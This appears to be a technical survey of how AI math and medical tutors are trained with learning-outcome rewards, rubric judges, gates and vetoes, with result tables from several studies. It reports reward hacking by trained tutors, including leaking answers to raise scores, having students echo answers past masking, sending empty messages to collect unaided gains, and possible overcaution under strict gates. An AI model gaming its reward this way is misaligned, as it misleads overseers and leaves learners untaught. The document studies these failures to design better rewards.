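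LearnLM's reward is a process reward with a new rubric for each conversation. Teachers can decide how much help students should get, which answers the objection that rubrics impose one theory of teaching. However, the reward measures how well the tutor follows instructions, so the tutor gets as much credit for following a bad instruction as for following a good one.

To evaluate LearnLM, educators played learners in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the transcripts. On average, the experts preferred LearnLM to the other models, with a preference strength of 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative about the training method, since LearnLM was based on that model and both received the same instructions. LearnLM is no longer a separate model, and Google has built its capabilities into Gemini since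 the 2.5 series.

### How well judges agree with experts

Human experts can't rate every training dialogue quickly enough, so process rewards depend on judges that can stand in for them. In MMTutorBench, scores from a judge using problem-specific rubrics correlated with human experts' scores at r = 0.725, compared with 0.625 for a standard LLM judge and 0.386 for ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The rubrics therefore seem to help, but the judge's scores still account for only about half of the variation in the experts' scores (0.725² ≈ 0.53).

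Yang, Guo and colleagues also compared two judge models and found a correlation above 0.98. The scores therefore hardly depend on which of the two is used, but both could be making the same mistakes. They also differed on some criteria. For one tutor, the first judge rated 34% of responses as brief enough and the second 59%.

Chang and colleagues checked their judge on 300 pairs of dialogues. Two experienced teachers chose the better dialogue in each pair, settling disagreements by discussion, and the judge made the same choice for 82.0% of the pairs. Agreement was 94.3% when the dialogues differed clearly in quality but 69.3% when they were close. GRPO training often compares dialogues of similar quality, because all the dialogues in a group come from the same tutor on the same problem. The judge's error rate in training may therefore be nearer to 30% than to 18%.

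Other judges agreed with the teachers less often. GPT-5.1 did so in 78.3% of cases, and Qwen3-32B, the base model for Chang and colleagues' judge, in 54.7%. The reward model from MathTutorBench, another benchmark for tutors, agreed in 50.7% of cases, about as often as guessing would. It was built to score single tutor turns, so its result mainly shows the risk of using a judge for a task it wasn't built for. Adak and colleagues report that LLM judges match human ratings better on some aspects of teaching than on others, which an overall agreement figure can hide.

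A judge that agrees with experts on a sample of dialogues also may not agree with them after the tutor is trained on its scores, because the tutor may have learned ways to score well that weren't in the sample.

Experts' judgments of a lesson can depend on whether they take part in it or read it afterwards. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, educators who played students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, but experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but considered it a poor tutor. The LearnLM Team thinks the readers' view is closer to good teaching. That may well be right, but neither group was learning anything new, so the comparison can't show which group judged learning better.

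If experts are wrong about what works, a judge could agree with them perfectly and still reward teaching that doesn't help students. Few studies check for this. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 76 provided evidence of at least teaching quality, but only 10 measured learning by real people. The LearnLM Team calls for randomized trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory trial of LearnLM, under human supervision, with 165 students in UK schools.

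## The case for combining the two rewards

A rubric can reflect experts' mistakes about what helps students, and a simulated student can improve simply because the tutor told it the answer. Some researchers therefore treat learning as the goal and use the rubric to limit how the tutor may pursue it. The rubric then only has to rule out methods that nearly everyone rejects, such as handing over the solution, rather than define excellent teaching. The tutor can search for the most effective of the remaining methods.

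Most published tutors trained on outcomes have a limit of this kind, even when their designers distrust rubrics. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that earlier rewards encode predefined notions of good teaching, and reward their own tutor for the simulated student's improvement. But they also have a language model check every message and block any that reveals the final answer. Yang and colleagues' chess tutor is an exception, since its reward is only the improvement in the student's move.

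### Scoring each reply twice

Scarlatos and colleagues apply both rewards to single replies. They started from MathDial, a set of mathematics dialogues in which crowd workers tutored GPT-3.5. For each tutor turn they gathered candidate replies from the crowd worker, from GPT-4o with the rubric in its prompt, and from two small Llama models with a generic prompt. Each candidate then received a score:

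score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is the knowledge-tracing model's estimate of the probability that the student's next reply will be correct, and r is GPT-4o's overall rating of the tutor's reply, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The rubric covers whether the tutor's reply is accurate, moves the student forward, identifies the error, gives a useful hint, withholds the answer and encourages the student. The weight λ is normally 0.5.

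Scarlatos and colleagues formed preference pairs from candidates whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and discarded closer pairs as too noisy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then applied DPO with 9,662 pairs.

One of their examples shows what the outcome score adds. A trader buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained model asked the student for half of $50, as a first step towards the cost of half a dozen. Both replies got 10 out of 10 on the rubric, so a process reward alone could not have separated them. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained model's. With λ at 0.5, the combined scores are 0.795 and 0.92, a large enough difference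 to form a pair.

The same example also shows a weakness. Halving $50 is much easier than finding a total profit, yet the question got full marks on a rubric meant to discourage oversimplified questions. Scarlatos and colleagues report that the trained tutor raised predicted correctness mainly by setting concrete, manageable tasks, some of which were simple arithmetic. Breaking a problem into steps is a respectable technique, but a student who answers each small question may never learn to find the steps, and predicting the student's next reply doesn't measure whether they have.

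On the test dialogues, the trained model had by far the highest predicted correctness and almost matched GPT-4o on the rubric:

| Source of the reply | Predicted chance of a correct student reply | Rubric rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

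The scores in both columns come from the same models that scored the training data. They show that a small model can be trained for both goals at once, but they don't show that students would learn more from it.

Scarlatos and colleagues also varied λ. Putting more weight on the outcome generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the rubric rating. However, raising λ from 0.75 to 1 did not increase predicted correctness further, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 reduced the rubric rating. So a little of each reward may help with the other's goal, although this is a single experiment on one model.

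Two university students compared replies from human tutors, GPT-4o and the trained model at 50 points in 10 dialogues, without knowing which was which. They ranked the replies by how likely each was to produce a correct answer. The trained model's average rank was 1.75, better than 2.12 for human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. It also scored highest on the rubric, with 8.55 compared with 7.36 for human tutors and 8.07 for GPT-4o. These differences were statistically significant, but the two students hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.06 between their rankings and 0.15 between their rubric ratings. The 50 points also came in runs of five per dialogue, so they are not fully independent. The evaluation is weak support for the trained model, and no real learners took part.

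### TutorRL

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, whose method later papers call TutorRL, combine the rewards over a whole dialogue:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

After the dialogue, the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts the tutored problem eight times, and r_sol is the share of attempts that succeed. r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the dialogue and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore r_sol for an accepted dialogue and r_sol − λ for a rejected one. A larger λ gives more weight to teaching here, but to the outcome in Scarlatos and colleagues' formula.

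Suppose a tutor can either tell the student the answer or guide the student towards it. If it tells, the student gets all eight attempts right but the dialogue is rejected. If it guides, the student gets five right and the dialogue is accepted. With λ = 0, telling earns 1 and guiding earns 0.625. With λ = 0.5, telling earns 0.5 and guiding still earns 0.625. Breaking the rules earns a higher reward when it raises the student's success rate by more than λ. The success rate can't rise by more than 1, so when λ is above 1, every accepted dialogue earns more than every rejected one.

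During training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judges each dialogue twice with each of two prompts, and a single rejection fails the dialogue. With the leakage prompt, the model rejects dialogues in which the tutor gives the full answer upfront or walks through the solution without involving the student, but it allows the tutor to correct mistakes and clarify ideas. With the helpfulness prompt, it rejects dialogues that have long messages, are dominated by the tutor or sound unnatural.

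Neither prompt covers mathematical correctness, so a reward based only on the two prompts could accept a mistaken lesson. One of the published dialogues contains such a lesson. In the problem, someone means to press a calculator's x² key, presses √x by mistake and gets 9. A tutor trained with λ = 0.75 leads the student to 9² = 81 and confirms 81 as the answer. But 81 is the number originally entered, and the correct answer is 81² = 6,561. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this dialogue as an example of good guidance. Their bad example is a DeepSeek V3 dialogue on the same problem, which reaches 6,561 but does all the work for the student. The outcome term would give the mistaken lesson little or no reward, because a student who repeats 81 fails the test.

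They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 problems with several values of λ and tested the resulting tutors on 500 others. They used a different model, Gemma3-27B, to judge leakage in the tests so that a tutor wouldn't get credit for exploiting the training judge. They also report scores from Ped-RM, MathTutorBench's reward model for single tutor turns, which they did not use in training.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Dialogues with leakage | Ped-RM |
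|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| λ = 1.5, with hidden planning | 17.0 | 7.4% | 4.9 |
| Hard version, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard version, λ = 1, with hidden planning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
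| Hard version, λ = 1, without r_sol | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With λ = 0, the judges had no influence, and the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues. The tutor trained without r_sol was rewarded only for the judges' approval. It gave away the solution in 3.4% of dialogues but raised the student's success rate by only 7.6 points, less than the untrained model did.

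But those two runs differ in more than the success term. The run without r_sol uses the "hard" version of the reward, in which a rejected dialogue gets a fixed −λ however well the student does. The other hard runs are a fairer comparison. In those, the student gained 12.6 points without hidden planning and 20.5 with it. Compared with the run without r_sol, rewarding the student's success added 5 to 13 points to the student's gain and increased leakage by only 2 to 3.5 points. This is the study's most direct evidence for combining the rewards.

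A developer can choose a compromise by setting λ to an intermediate value. At λ = 0.75, the student's gain was about six times as large as with LearnLM, and leakage was 10.6%. But raising λ does not always reduce leakage, which was 7.8 points higher at λ = 1 than at 0.75. That difference is too large to come from the choice of 500 test problems and probably reflects variation between training runs. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their tutors as tracing a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other tutor has both a larger gain and less leakage. The tutor with λ = 1 is not on it, because those with λ = 0.75 and λ = 1.25 did better on both measures. At about $400 per run, a developer can afford to try several values with a model this small, but can't assume that the best one will also be best for another model.

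Some of the improvement carried over to MathTutorBench, where tutors continue existing dialogues. On its scaffolding task, Ped-RM scored the untrained model's reply above the human teacher's 37% of the time. This rose to 39% with λ = 0, 48% with λ = 0.75 and 57% with λ = 1.25, so most of the gain came from the judges' contribution. However, the λ = 0.75 tutor's own problem-solving accuracy on the benchmark fell from 87% to 79%, close to the 77% of the version trained by imitation. The much smaller loss on GSM8K was for the hard version, so reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve a tutor's mathematical ability.

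Under Macina and colleagues' different test conditions, a TutorRL tutor handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues.

### What a low gain can mean

The fall from 36.2 points to 21.2 may overstate how much learning is given up for better teaching, because leaked answers inflate the gain in this test. A tutor that stops leaking answers loses points even if the student understands just as much.

A low gain can also follow good teaching if the test doesn't measure what the student learned. For example, a tutor might spend a lesson on why a student keeps adding denominators when adding fractions, and end before the student has finished the problem. The student may do better on every later fraction problem, but the reward is based only on the unfinished one.

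The gain also depends on the tutor's own math ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 66% of these problems and the student solved 25%, so on many problems the tutor may have lacked a correct method to teach. A tutor that was better at math could easily produce a larger gain even with a worse teaching style.

A low gain is still not a good sign. LearnLM has the highest Ped-RM score in the table and the lowest gain, which could mean either that it teaches excellently in ways the test can't detect or that it leaves students stuck.

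### Weighted sums, gates and vetoes

A developer who wants both rewards still has to decide what happens when they conflict. The main options give the tutor different incentives:

| Method | What happens when the tutor breaks a rule | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The reward falls by a set amount | Breaking the rule pays if it brings enough benefit elsewhere |
| Hard gate | The student's success no longer counts, and the dialogue gets a fixed penalty | The tutor must meet the rule first, and then only learning matters |
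| Veto | A critical failure replaces the whole reward with a large penalty | Critical failures never pay, but the tutor can still trade lesser faults against other goals |

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between teaching and results. Wang and colleagues compare their science tutors using a summary score equal to the success rate minus half the leakage rate, so a tutor that leaks in 20 more dialogues out of 100 keeps the same score if it succeeds in 10 more. Rewards that contain no test of learning can also set exchange rates. *TACT* (2026) describes an English tutor whose reward adds up scores for reply quality and subtracts weighted penalties for leakage and for going off task, so high marks elsewhere can make up for a leak.

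*UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that rewards the right amount of help. One part of its reward measures progress, based on the probability the student model assigns to correct replies and how close its actual reply is to one. The other part divides help into five levels, from open questions that give nothing away to a worked example of a similar problem. At each turn, the target is one level below the level at which the student model is most likely to respond correctly. If the student does best with step-by-step instructions, for example, the tutor should only name the relevant concept. The tutor earns a bonus for hitting the target and loses more the further it is from the target in either direction.

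This makes the assistance dilemma part of the reward by penalizing the tutor for withholding help as well as for giving away answers. A judge that only checks for leaked answers cannot penalize withholding. But the target depends entirely on how a frozen language model responds to hints, and "one level lower" is a rule of thumb, not a finding about how much difficulty helps a learner.

In GRPO training, the penalty in a weighted sum has no effect when the judges reject all eight dialogues about a problem. Each reward contains the same −λ, so subtracting the group average removes it. The tutor is then trained only on the student's success, however large λ is. If all eight dialogues leak the answer, training favours the one whose leak most improves the student's success.

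The hard version of TutorRL avoids this by giving every rejected dialogue the same reward. But the tutor then learns nothing from a group if all eight dialogues are rejected. If a model leaks in 93% of dialogues, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did in Macina and colleagues' tests, and leaks are equally likely on every problem, all eight dialogues will leak about 56% of the time (0.93⁸). Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured a leak rate of 29.3% for the same model, and at that rate all eight would almost never leak. A gate therefore works best on a tutor that already passes it fairly often.

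A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, since one wrong rejection cancels the reward for everything the student learned. This could make a tutor overcautious. TutorRL's results are mixed. Without hidden planning, the hard version leaked about as much as the weighted sum with λ = 1.5 (5.3% and 5.4%), but the student gained 12.6 points, compared with 21.2 for the weighted sum. With planning, the hard version did better on both measures.

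Using the rubric as a gate comes closest to treating outcomes as the goal and rubrics as the limit. The gate gives no extra credit for exceeding the standard, so a tutor that barely passes gets the same reward as one that far exceeds it if their students do equally well. Macina and colleagues' penalties for factual errors and leaked solutions are gates of this kind. A developer who also wants warmth or patience would have to make it a condition of passing or reward it separately.

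Xu and colleagues apply their gates to single messages. If a message reveals the final answer, the simulated student never sees it, and the tutor gets a scripted reply asking it not to show the answer. Another gate blocks messages that don't match the kind of help a particular student prefers, such as a plan of the steps or a comparison of alternatives. The tutor has to work out the preference from the replies. Blocked messages earn no credit, but the rest of the dialogue still can. However, the gate against revealing answers only covers the final answer, so the tutor may still show intermediate steps and partial solutions.

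Simulated students taught by Xu and colleagues' tutor solved 69.0% of the test problems, compared with 48.6% for the untrained tutor and 52.7% for one trained with Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method. The test favours Xu and colleagues' tutor because it uses the same kinds of gate as that tutor's training. When the tutor was trained only with students who had no preferences, the figure fell to 52.0%. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from learning to satisfy different preferences, and little from blocking answers instead of penalizing them.

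*ClinTutor-R1* is the clearest example of a veto. The tutor guides a group of medical students through a case, and a judge scores each of its responses on three axes: format and whether the guidance is an open question, how well the tutor analyses each student and the group, and clinical accuracy and safety. The reward is normally the sum of these scores, but a malformed, factually wrong or unsafe response receives −15 regardless of the scores. The final reward does not include the students' success because, in early experiments, a tutor rewarded when the group reached the right diagnosis learned to reveal it.

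The veto applied to 8–12% of responses early in training and to fewer than 2% later. When the developers removed it, the tutor's safety score in simulated ward rounds fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while its scores for teaching strategy and group management fell by only 0.03 and 0.02. The veto therefore improved safety without visibly harming teaching. The ordinary accuracy and safety scores seem to have contributed less, since removing them lowered the tutor's safety score only to 7.55, perhaps because that run kept the veto.

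A penalty this large also affects how the tutor learns from acceptable responses. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight score 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7. If the eighth scores 6, the responses that scored 5 get an advantage of −1.41 and those that scored 7 get +1.41. If the eighth is vetoed at −15, the advantages become +0.23 and +0.52. Training then encourages even the weakest of the seven, and the tutor learns much more about avoiding the critical failure than about teaching well. That priority is reasonable in medicine, and the effect matters less as vetoes become rare. But such a large penalty would be a poor way to treat a common, minor fault, such as a message that is slightly too long.

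## Whether a test of learning can tell teaching from telling

Penalties, gates and vetoes all try to stop a tutor from earning a reward by giving away the answer. Macina and colleagues examine why giving away the answer earns a reward in the first place, and they trace it to the way researchers test the simulated student.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues test the student on the same problem it was tutored on, with the dialogue still in view, so the student can copy a solution the tutor has revealed. A good question raises the success rate only as far as the student can reason from it, so the tutor gets the highest reward for telling the student the solution.

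Schools avoid this by asking new questions and taking away the teacher's notes. EDUARDO, a method from Macina and colleagues, tests a simulated student the same way and adds two gates.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

The student discusses one problem with the tutor and is then tested on its variant from the set of 8,671 pairs. Macina and colleagues wanted the variant to be about as hard as the original. They rejected a variant if the student already solved it more than 75% of the time, or if the student's success rates on the variant and the original differed by more than 37.5 percentage points. In the training set, the student solves 28.9% of the originals and 28.0% of the variants without help.

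The variants stay close to the originals. In one pair, the tutored problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the test problem is the same with 34,034. The answers differ (53 and 50), so memorizing the first doesn't help. But the two numbers share four of their five prime factors, so a student that has written down the first factorization has most of the second. In another pair, the student counts the triangles with an even perimeter and sides of 5 and 2,008, then does the same for sides of 7 and 2,024. The student has to redo the count, but the method is identical. These pairs test a modest form of near transfer. Research on AI tutors provides little evidence about anything harder, since Adak and colleagues found especially thin evidence on transfer and delayed retention.

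Before the masked post-test, the program replaces every message from the tutor with "(hidden)". It leaves the student's own messages and the order of turns alone, so the student still sees what looks like a normal chat. The student then attempts the new problem 16 times.

Because the tutor's messages are masked during the test, an explanation counts only if it changes what the student writes. Even an excellent explanation is lost if the student just replies "OK, I see", but a reply such as "so I should divide by the smallest prime first" remains available during the test. People usually remember part of a clear explanation just from listening to it, so the test probably undervalues explanation.

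Masking also has a loophole. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which Macina and colleagues call "answer-echo laundering". Masking doesn't remove the repeated words because they are in the student's turn. Changing the problem makes a repeated final answer useless, but a repeated method still helps.

### The gates and the reward

An LLM judge, Qwen3.6-27B, applies two gates to each finished dialogue. It sees what the student saw, plus the problem and the correct answer, and votes three times on each gate.

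The gate for factual correctness rejects a dialogue if the tutor says something false, tells the student that a correct step is wrong, or lets a mistake stand until the end. The tutor can make these errors because it never sees the reference solution and has to solve the problem itself. The gate also rejects a dialogue if it contains garbled messages, if the tutor never engages with the problem, or if the tutor asks the student to repeat what the tutor has just said. This last check closes the loophole if the judge notices the request.

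The tutor fails the gate against handing over the solution if it states the final answer before the student has reached it, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution so that only arithmetic remains. Phrasing a hint as a question does not exempt it. "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling because the tutor has already chosen to factor, which is the hard part.

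The training program then computes the reward as follows:

- If either gate fails: reward = −0.2
- If both gates pass and the student improved: reward = normalized gain × efficiency
- If both gates pass and the student didn't improve: reward = post − pre

The pre and post success rates are for the new problem. Efficiency is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the tutor's messages exceed 150 tokens (word fragments) or its hidden planning exceeds 512 tokens per turn. A tutor that writes 300 tokens in every message keeps half of its gain.

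The penalty is so small that a tutor can receive a lower reward for confusing a student than for giving away the solution. For example, a lesson that passes both gates but confuses the student, lowering the success rate from 0.50 to 0.25, receives a reward of −0.25.

### A worked example

Suppose a simulated student solves both problems in a pair 25% of the time before the lesson. One tutor tells it the solution, and another guides it. The numbers in this example are invented.

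On the tutored problem, with the dialogue in view, the student reaches 0.95 after telling and 0.70 after guiding. The normalized gains are (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.93 and (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. On the new problem, with the tutor's words hidden, the student reaches 0.43 either way, for a gain of 0.18 / 0.75 = 0.24. If neither tutor is long-winded, the rewards are:

| Test | Telling | Guiding |
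|---|---|---|
| Tutored problem, dialogue in view, no gates | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| New problem, tutor's words hidden, no gates | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| New problem, tutor's words hidden, with gates | −0.20 | 0.24 |

If the tutor tells in four of the eight dialogues in a GRPO group and guides in the other four, the ordinary test gives telling an advantage of +1 and guiding −1, so training makes telling more common. Using the masked test and the gates reverses the signs, so training makes guiding more common.

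With the masked test alone, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as Chang and colleagues do, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A tutor that started out telling half the time will therefore continue to do so, because, as Macina and colleagues point out, training doesn't remove a behavior it doesn't penalize.

In practice, the rewards would differ by chance. With 16 attempts, a success rate of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.12, which becomes 0.17 after normalization, or more than two thirds of the gain. GRPO would scale up these chance differences and train on them. But they would favour telling as often as guiding, so their effects should roughly cancel out over many groups. The same reasoning applies to DPPO, the more stable variant of GRPO that Macina and colleagues use with groups of 16.

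Even when a gate gives detected leaks a reward of −0.2, changing the test helps because judges miss some leaks. With a perfect judge, the change would be unnecessary, at least for preventing leaks. In the ordinary test, an undetected leak earns 0.93. If the judge catches a share q of leaks, telling earns 0.93 − 1.13q on average, which is more than the 0.60 for guiding unless the judge catches at least about 29% of leaks. In the masked test, an undetected leak earns only 0.24, the same as guiding, so telling earns less on average even if the judge catches very few leaks.

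This is the main advantage over TutorRL's weighted sum, whose penalty the developer has to tune. Macina and colleagues used the same penalty for tutors from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

### What each part contributes

Macina and colleagues retrained their 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part of the method missing each time to see which parts matter. They tested the resulting tutors on 494 new problems and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge leakage. They also cut off existing MathDial conversations in the middle and had each tutor write the next message. They used Ped-RM, the MathTutorBench reward model, to score this message and compare it with the human teacher's.

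| Version | Gain on new problem | Leakage | Ped-RM | Wins against human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 7.92 | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 6.10 | 65% |
| Tested on the tutored problem | +0.23 | 47% | 5.25 | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words* | +0.24 | 13% | 6.48 | 65% |
| Untrained* | +0.10 | 17% | 2.08 | 30% |

*Gain and leakage are unreliable.*

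The four trained versions produced nearly identical gains, and their 95% confidence intervals, each about ±0.04, overlap almost completely. But the tutor without gates gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the full version, and the masked test couldn't detect this difference. According to Macina and colleagues, the gain levels off at about 0.24 whether the student works out the answer or copies it.

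The result for the tutored problem fits the argument about imperfect judges. That version leaked the answer in 47% of dialogues, even though it kept the gates and the masking. When the test repeats the tutored problem, an answer that the judge misses and that ends up in the student's own message earns the tutor more reward.

The leakage rates in the two rows with asterisks may be too low, because many of the tutor's messages were empty and an empty message can't leak anything. Without masking, 27% of messages reached the student empty because the tutor's planning had used up the space, and 40% of the dialogues ran out of room before they finished. The 13% leakage rate in that row is therefore no evidence that masking makes leakage worse. The untrained model had the same problem, with 70% of its messages empty. Its true leakage rate is unknown, so we can't tell whether training without gates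 increased leakage or left it unchanged.

Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, at one size, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test problems. Single runs can differ considerably, as TutorRL's did, but a 30-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. I would put less weight on the 16-point difference between the full method and the version tested on the tutored problem.

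The effect on teaching quality also depends on the dataset. On Eedi, another collection of tutoring dialogues, removing any one part lowered the Ped-RM score from 8.83 to between 7.36 and 8.18. But the tutor without gates beat the human teacher slightly more often than the full tutor did (74.0% versus 72.4%).

The full method still leaked in 31% of dialogues, despite a gate designed to prevent leaks. The 100 or so training steps may have been too few to eliminate leaking, or Qwen3.6-27B, the judge used during training, may have accepted dialogues that Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected.

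### Why the gain is a weak way to rank tutors

Macina and colleagues call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors, and their comparison with other models shows why. In this table, the student's test hides the tutor's words for both problems:

| Tutor | Leakage | Gain on new problem | Gain on tutored problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | +0.21 | +0.41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7% | +0.24 | +0.46 |
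| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% | +0.22 | +0.44 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 9% | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| EDUARDO-4B | 31% | +0.25 | +0.37 |
| EDUARDO-4B without gates | 61% | +0.23 | +0.38 |
| TutorRL-7B | 83% | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | +0.19 | +0.20 |

Qwen3-14B gives away the solution in almost every dialogue, yet the student gains nearly as much on the new problem as it does with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true gain with Qwen3-14B may be higher, because 26% of its dialogues reached the length limit. When Gemini rated whole dialogues for teaching quality from 1 to 5, it gave Qwen3-14B 1.24 and itself 4.75. Even allowing for some bias in its own favour, the two tutors are very different. A developer who chose a tutor by gain would also prefer EDUARDO-4B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although EDUARDO-4B gives away the solution about six times as often. The EDUARDO tutors also had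 the advantage of training with this particular student.

The last column separates the tutors better. The three that leak most have gains of 0.18 to 0.22 on the tutored problem, and the others have gains of 0.37 or more. A likely reason is that a student who is given the answer writes little of the solution itself, so it has little left when the tutor's words are removed. The three tutors that leak most are also older or weaker models, which may explain some of the gap. But the result for EDUARDO-4B without gates is a reason not to use this measure as a reward. It leaks in 61% of dialogues and still has a gain of 0.38, so a tutor can evidently learn to give away the solution and also get the student to write it down.

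Part of the difficulty is that much of the gain doesn't come from the tutor. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B sent mostly empty messages, and the student still gained 0.10, presumably because it wrote out its own attempts at one problem before trying a similar one. Macina and colleagues noticed during development that some tutors exploited this by sending empty messages and collecting the reward for the student's unaided work. A useful baseline would be the gain of a student that works on the first problem without a tutor, since only the gain beyond that comes from the tutor.

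*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline of this kind but prevents leaks in another way, by never showing the tutor the test question. The tutor gets a list of syllabus topics that the question draws on, sometimes with example problems, and teaches those topics for up to 30 turns. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then answers the question, which comes from China's college entrance examination. It can see the whole dialogue as it does so, because the tutor couldn't have given the answer away.

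In mathematics, the best tutor raised the student's success rate by 7.63 percentage points, but listing the topics in the student's instructions, with no lesson, raised it by 4.37 points. The lesson itself therefore added about 3.3 points, less than half of the tutor's apparent benefit.

Hiding the exam question from the tutor prevents it from leaking the answer, but doesn't favour guiding over lecturing. A tutor that explains every method in full and asks nothing can do well in Li and colleagues' test, since the student can consult the explanation during the exam. This may be acceptable for introducing a new topic, when learners often need a clear explanation, but it makes the test a poor reward for a tutor that should get students to work things out. Hiding the question also doesn't suit homework help, because the tutor has to see the student's problem.

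### Results on other benchmarks

Because the gain ranks tutors so poorly, Macina and colleagues use it only to show that training improved what it was supposed to improve. For their claims about teaching quality they rely on benchmarks that played no part in the reward. These are the results on MathDial, with leakage from the 494 test problems:

| Size | Ped-RM, before and after | Wins against human teacher | Leakage |
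|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 2.08 → 7.92 | 30% → 78% | 17%* → 31% |
| 9B | 3.02 → 8.29 | 38% → 82% | 23%* → 25% |
| 14B | 7.01 → 7.09 | 70% → 71% | 98% → 32% |
| 27B | 8.34 → 9.04 | 82% → 89% | 9% → 9% |

*Unreliable because many messages were empty.*

The trained 27-billion-parameter tutor has the highest Ped-RM score of the models compared, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 7.63. On Eedi, however, it won 82.3% of comparisons, slightly less than the 84.3% it won before training. The large improvements at 4B and 9B are probably due partly to the trained tutors' shorter planning, since the untrained models often failed to produce a message at all.

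Ped-RM scores and leakage seem almost unrelated here. Training cut the 14B model's leakage by two thirds but did not change its Ped-RM score, while the 27B model's score rose with no change in leakage. One reason may be that Ped-RM scores a single message in the middle of someone else's conversation, and a tutor can write one sensible message there and still give away the solution when it teaches a whole lesson. A high Ped-RM score is therefore weak evidence that a tutor withholds answers.

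The 14B result is encouraging for gates in one respect, because training cut leakage from 98% to 32%. At 98% leakage, all 16 dialogues would fail the gate in about 70% of groups if leaks were equally likely on every problem, but the other groups were apparently enough for training to work.

TutorMoments uses a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, as the student. Under a plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B did best on two of the three measures. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for guiding the student in manageable steps, compared with 0.60 for the same model before training and 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.8. It also did best at avoiding excessive help, with 0.76, but its 0.44 for rigour was below Claude's 0.48. These results suggest that at least some of what the tutor learned carries over to a student other than the Llama model used in training.

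The results change when the prompt includes the benchmark's rubric. Claude then scored 0.98 for guidance, 0.97 for avoiding excessive help and 0.92 for rigour, and EDUARDO-27B scored 0.98, 0.86 and 0.67. For a developer with access to a frontier model, putting the criteria in the prompt worked better than training a smaller tutor on learning gains. EDUARDO's advantage is speed. Under the plain prompt, it used about 155 tokens of hidden planning per message, compared with 369 to 970 for the others. The efficiency factor in its reward probably explains some of the difference.

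### Why published leakage rates conflict

Macina and colleagues measured a leakage rate of 83% for TutorRL-7B, far above the 5% to 25% that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported for tutors trained with a penalty.

The released tutor may not be one of those in the original results. Its developers describe the training on the model card, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, but don't state the penalty weight, so it's impossible to match the tutor to a particular run. This can't explain most of the discrepancy, though, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the untrained model it started from, shows an even larger one:

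| | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Macina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 500 from BigMath | 494 from BigMath |
| Simulated student | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Longest dialogue | 16 turns | 21 turns |
| Instructions to the tutor | Don't reveal the answer | Don't reveal the answer, or name the method before the student tries |
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
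| What counts as a leak | Giving the answer or most of the solution without involving the student | Also naming the key method too early, or leaving only arithmetic |
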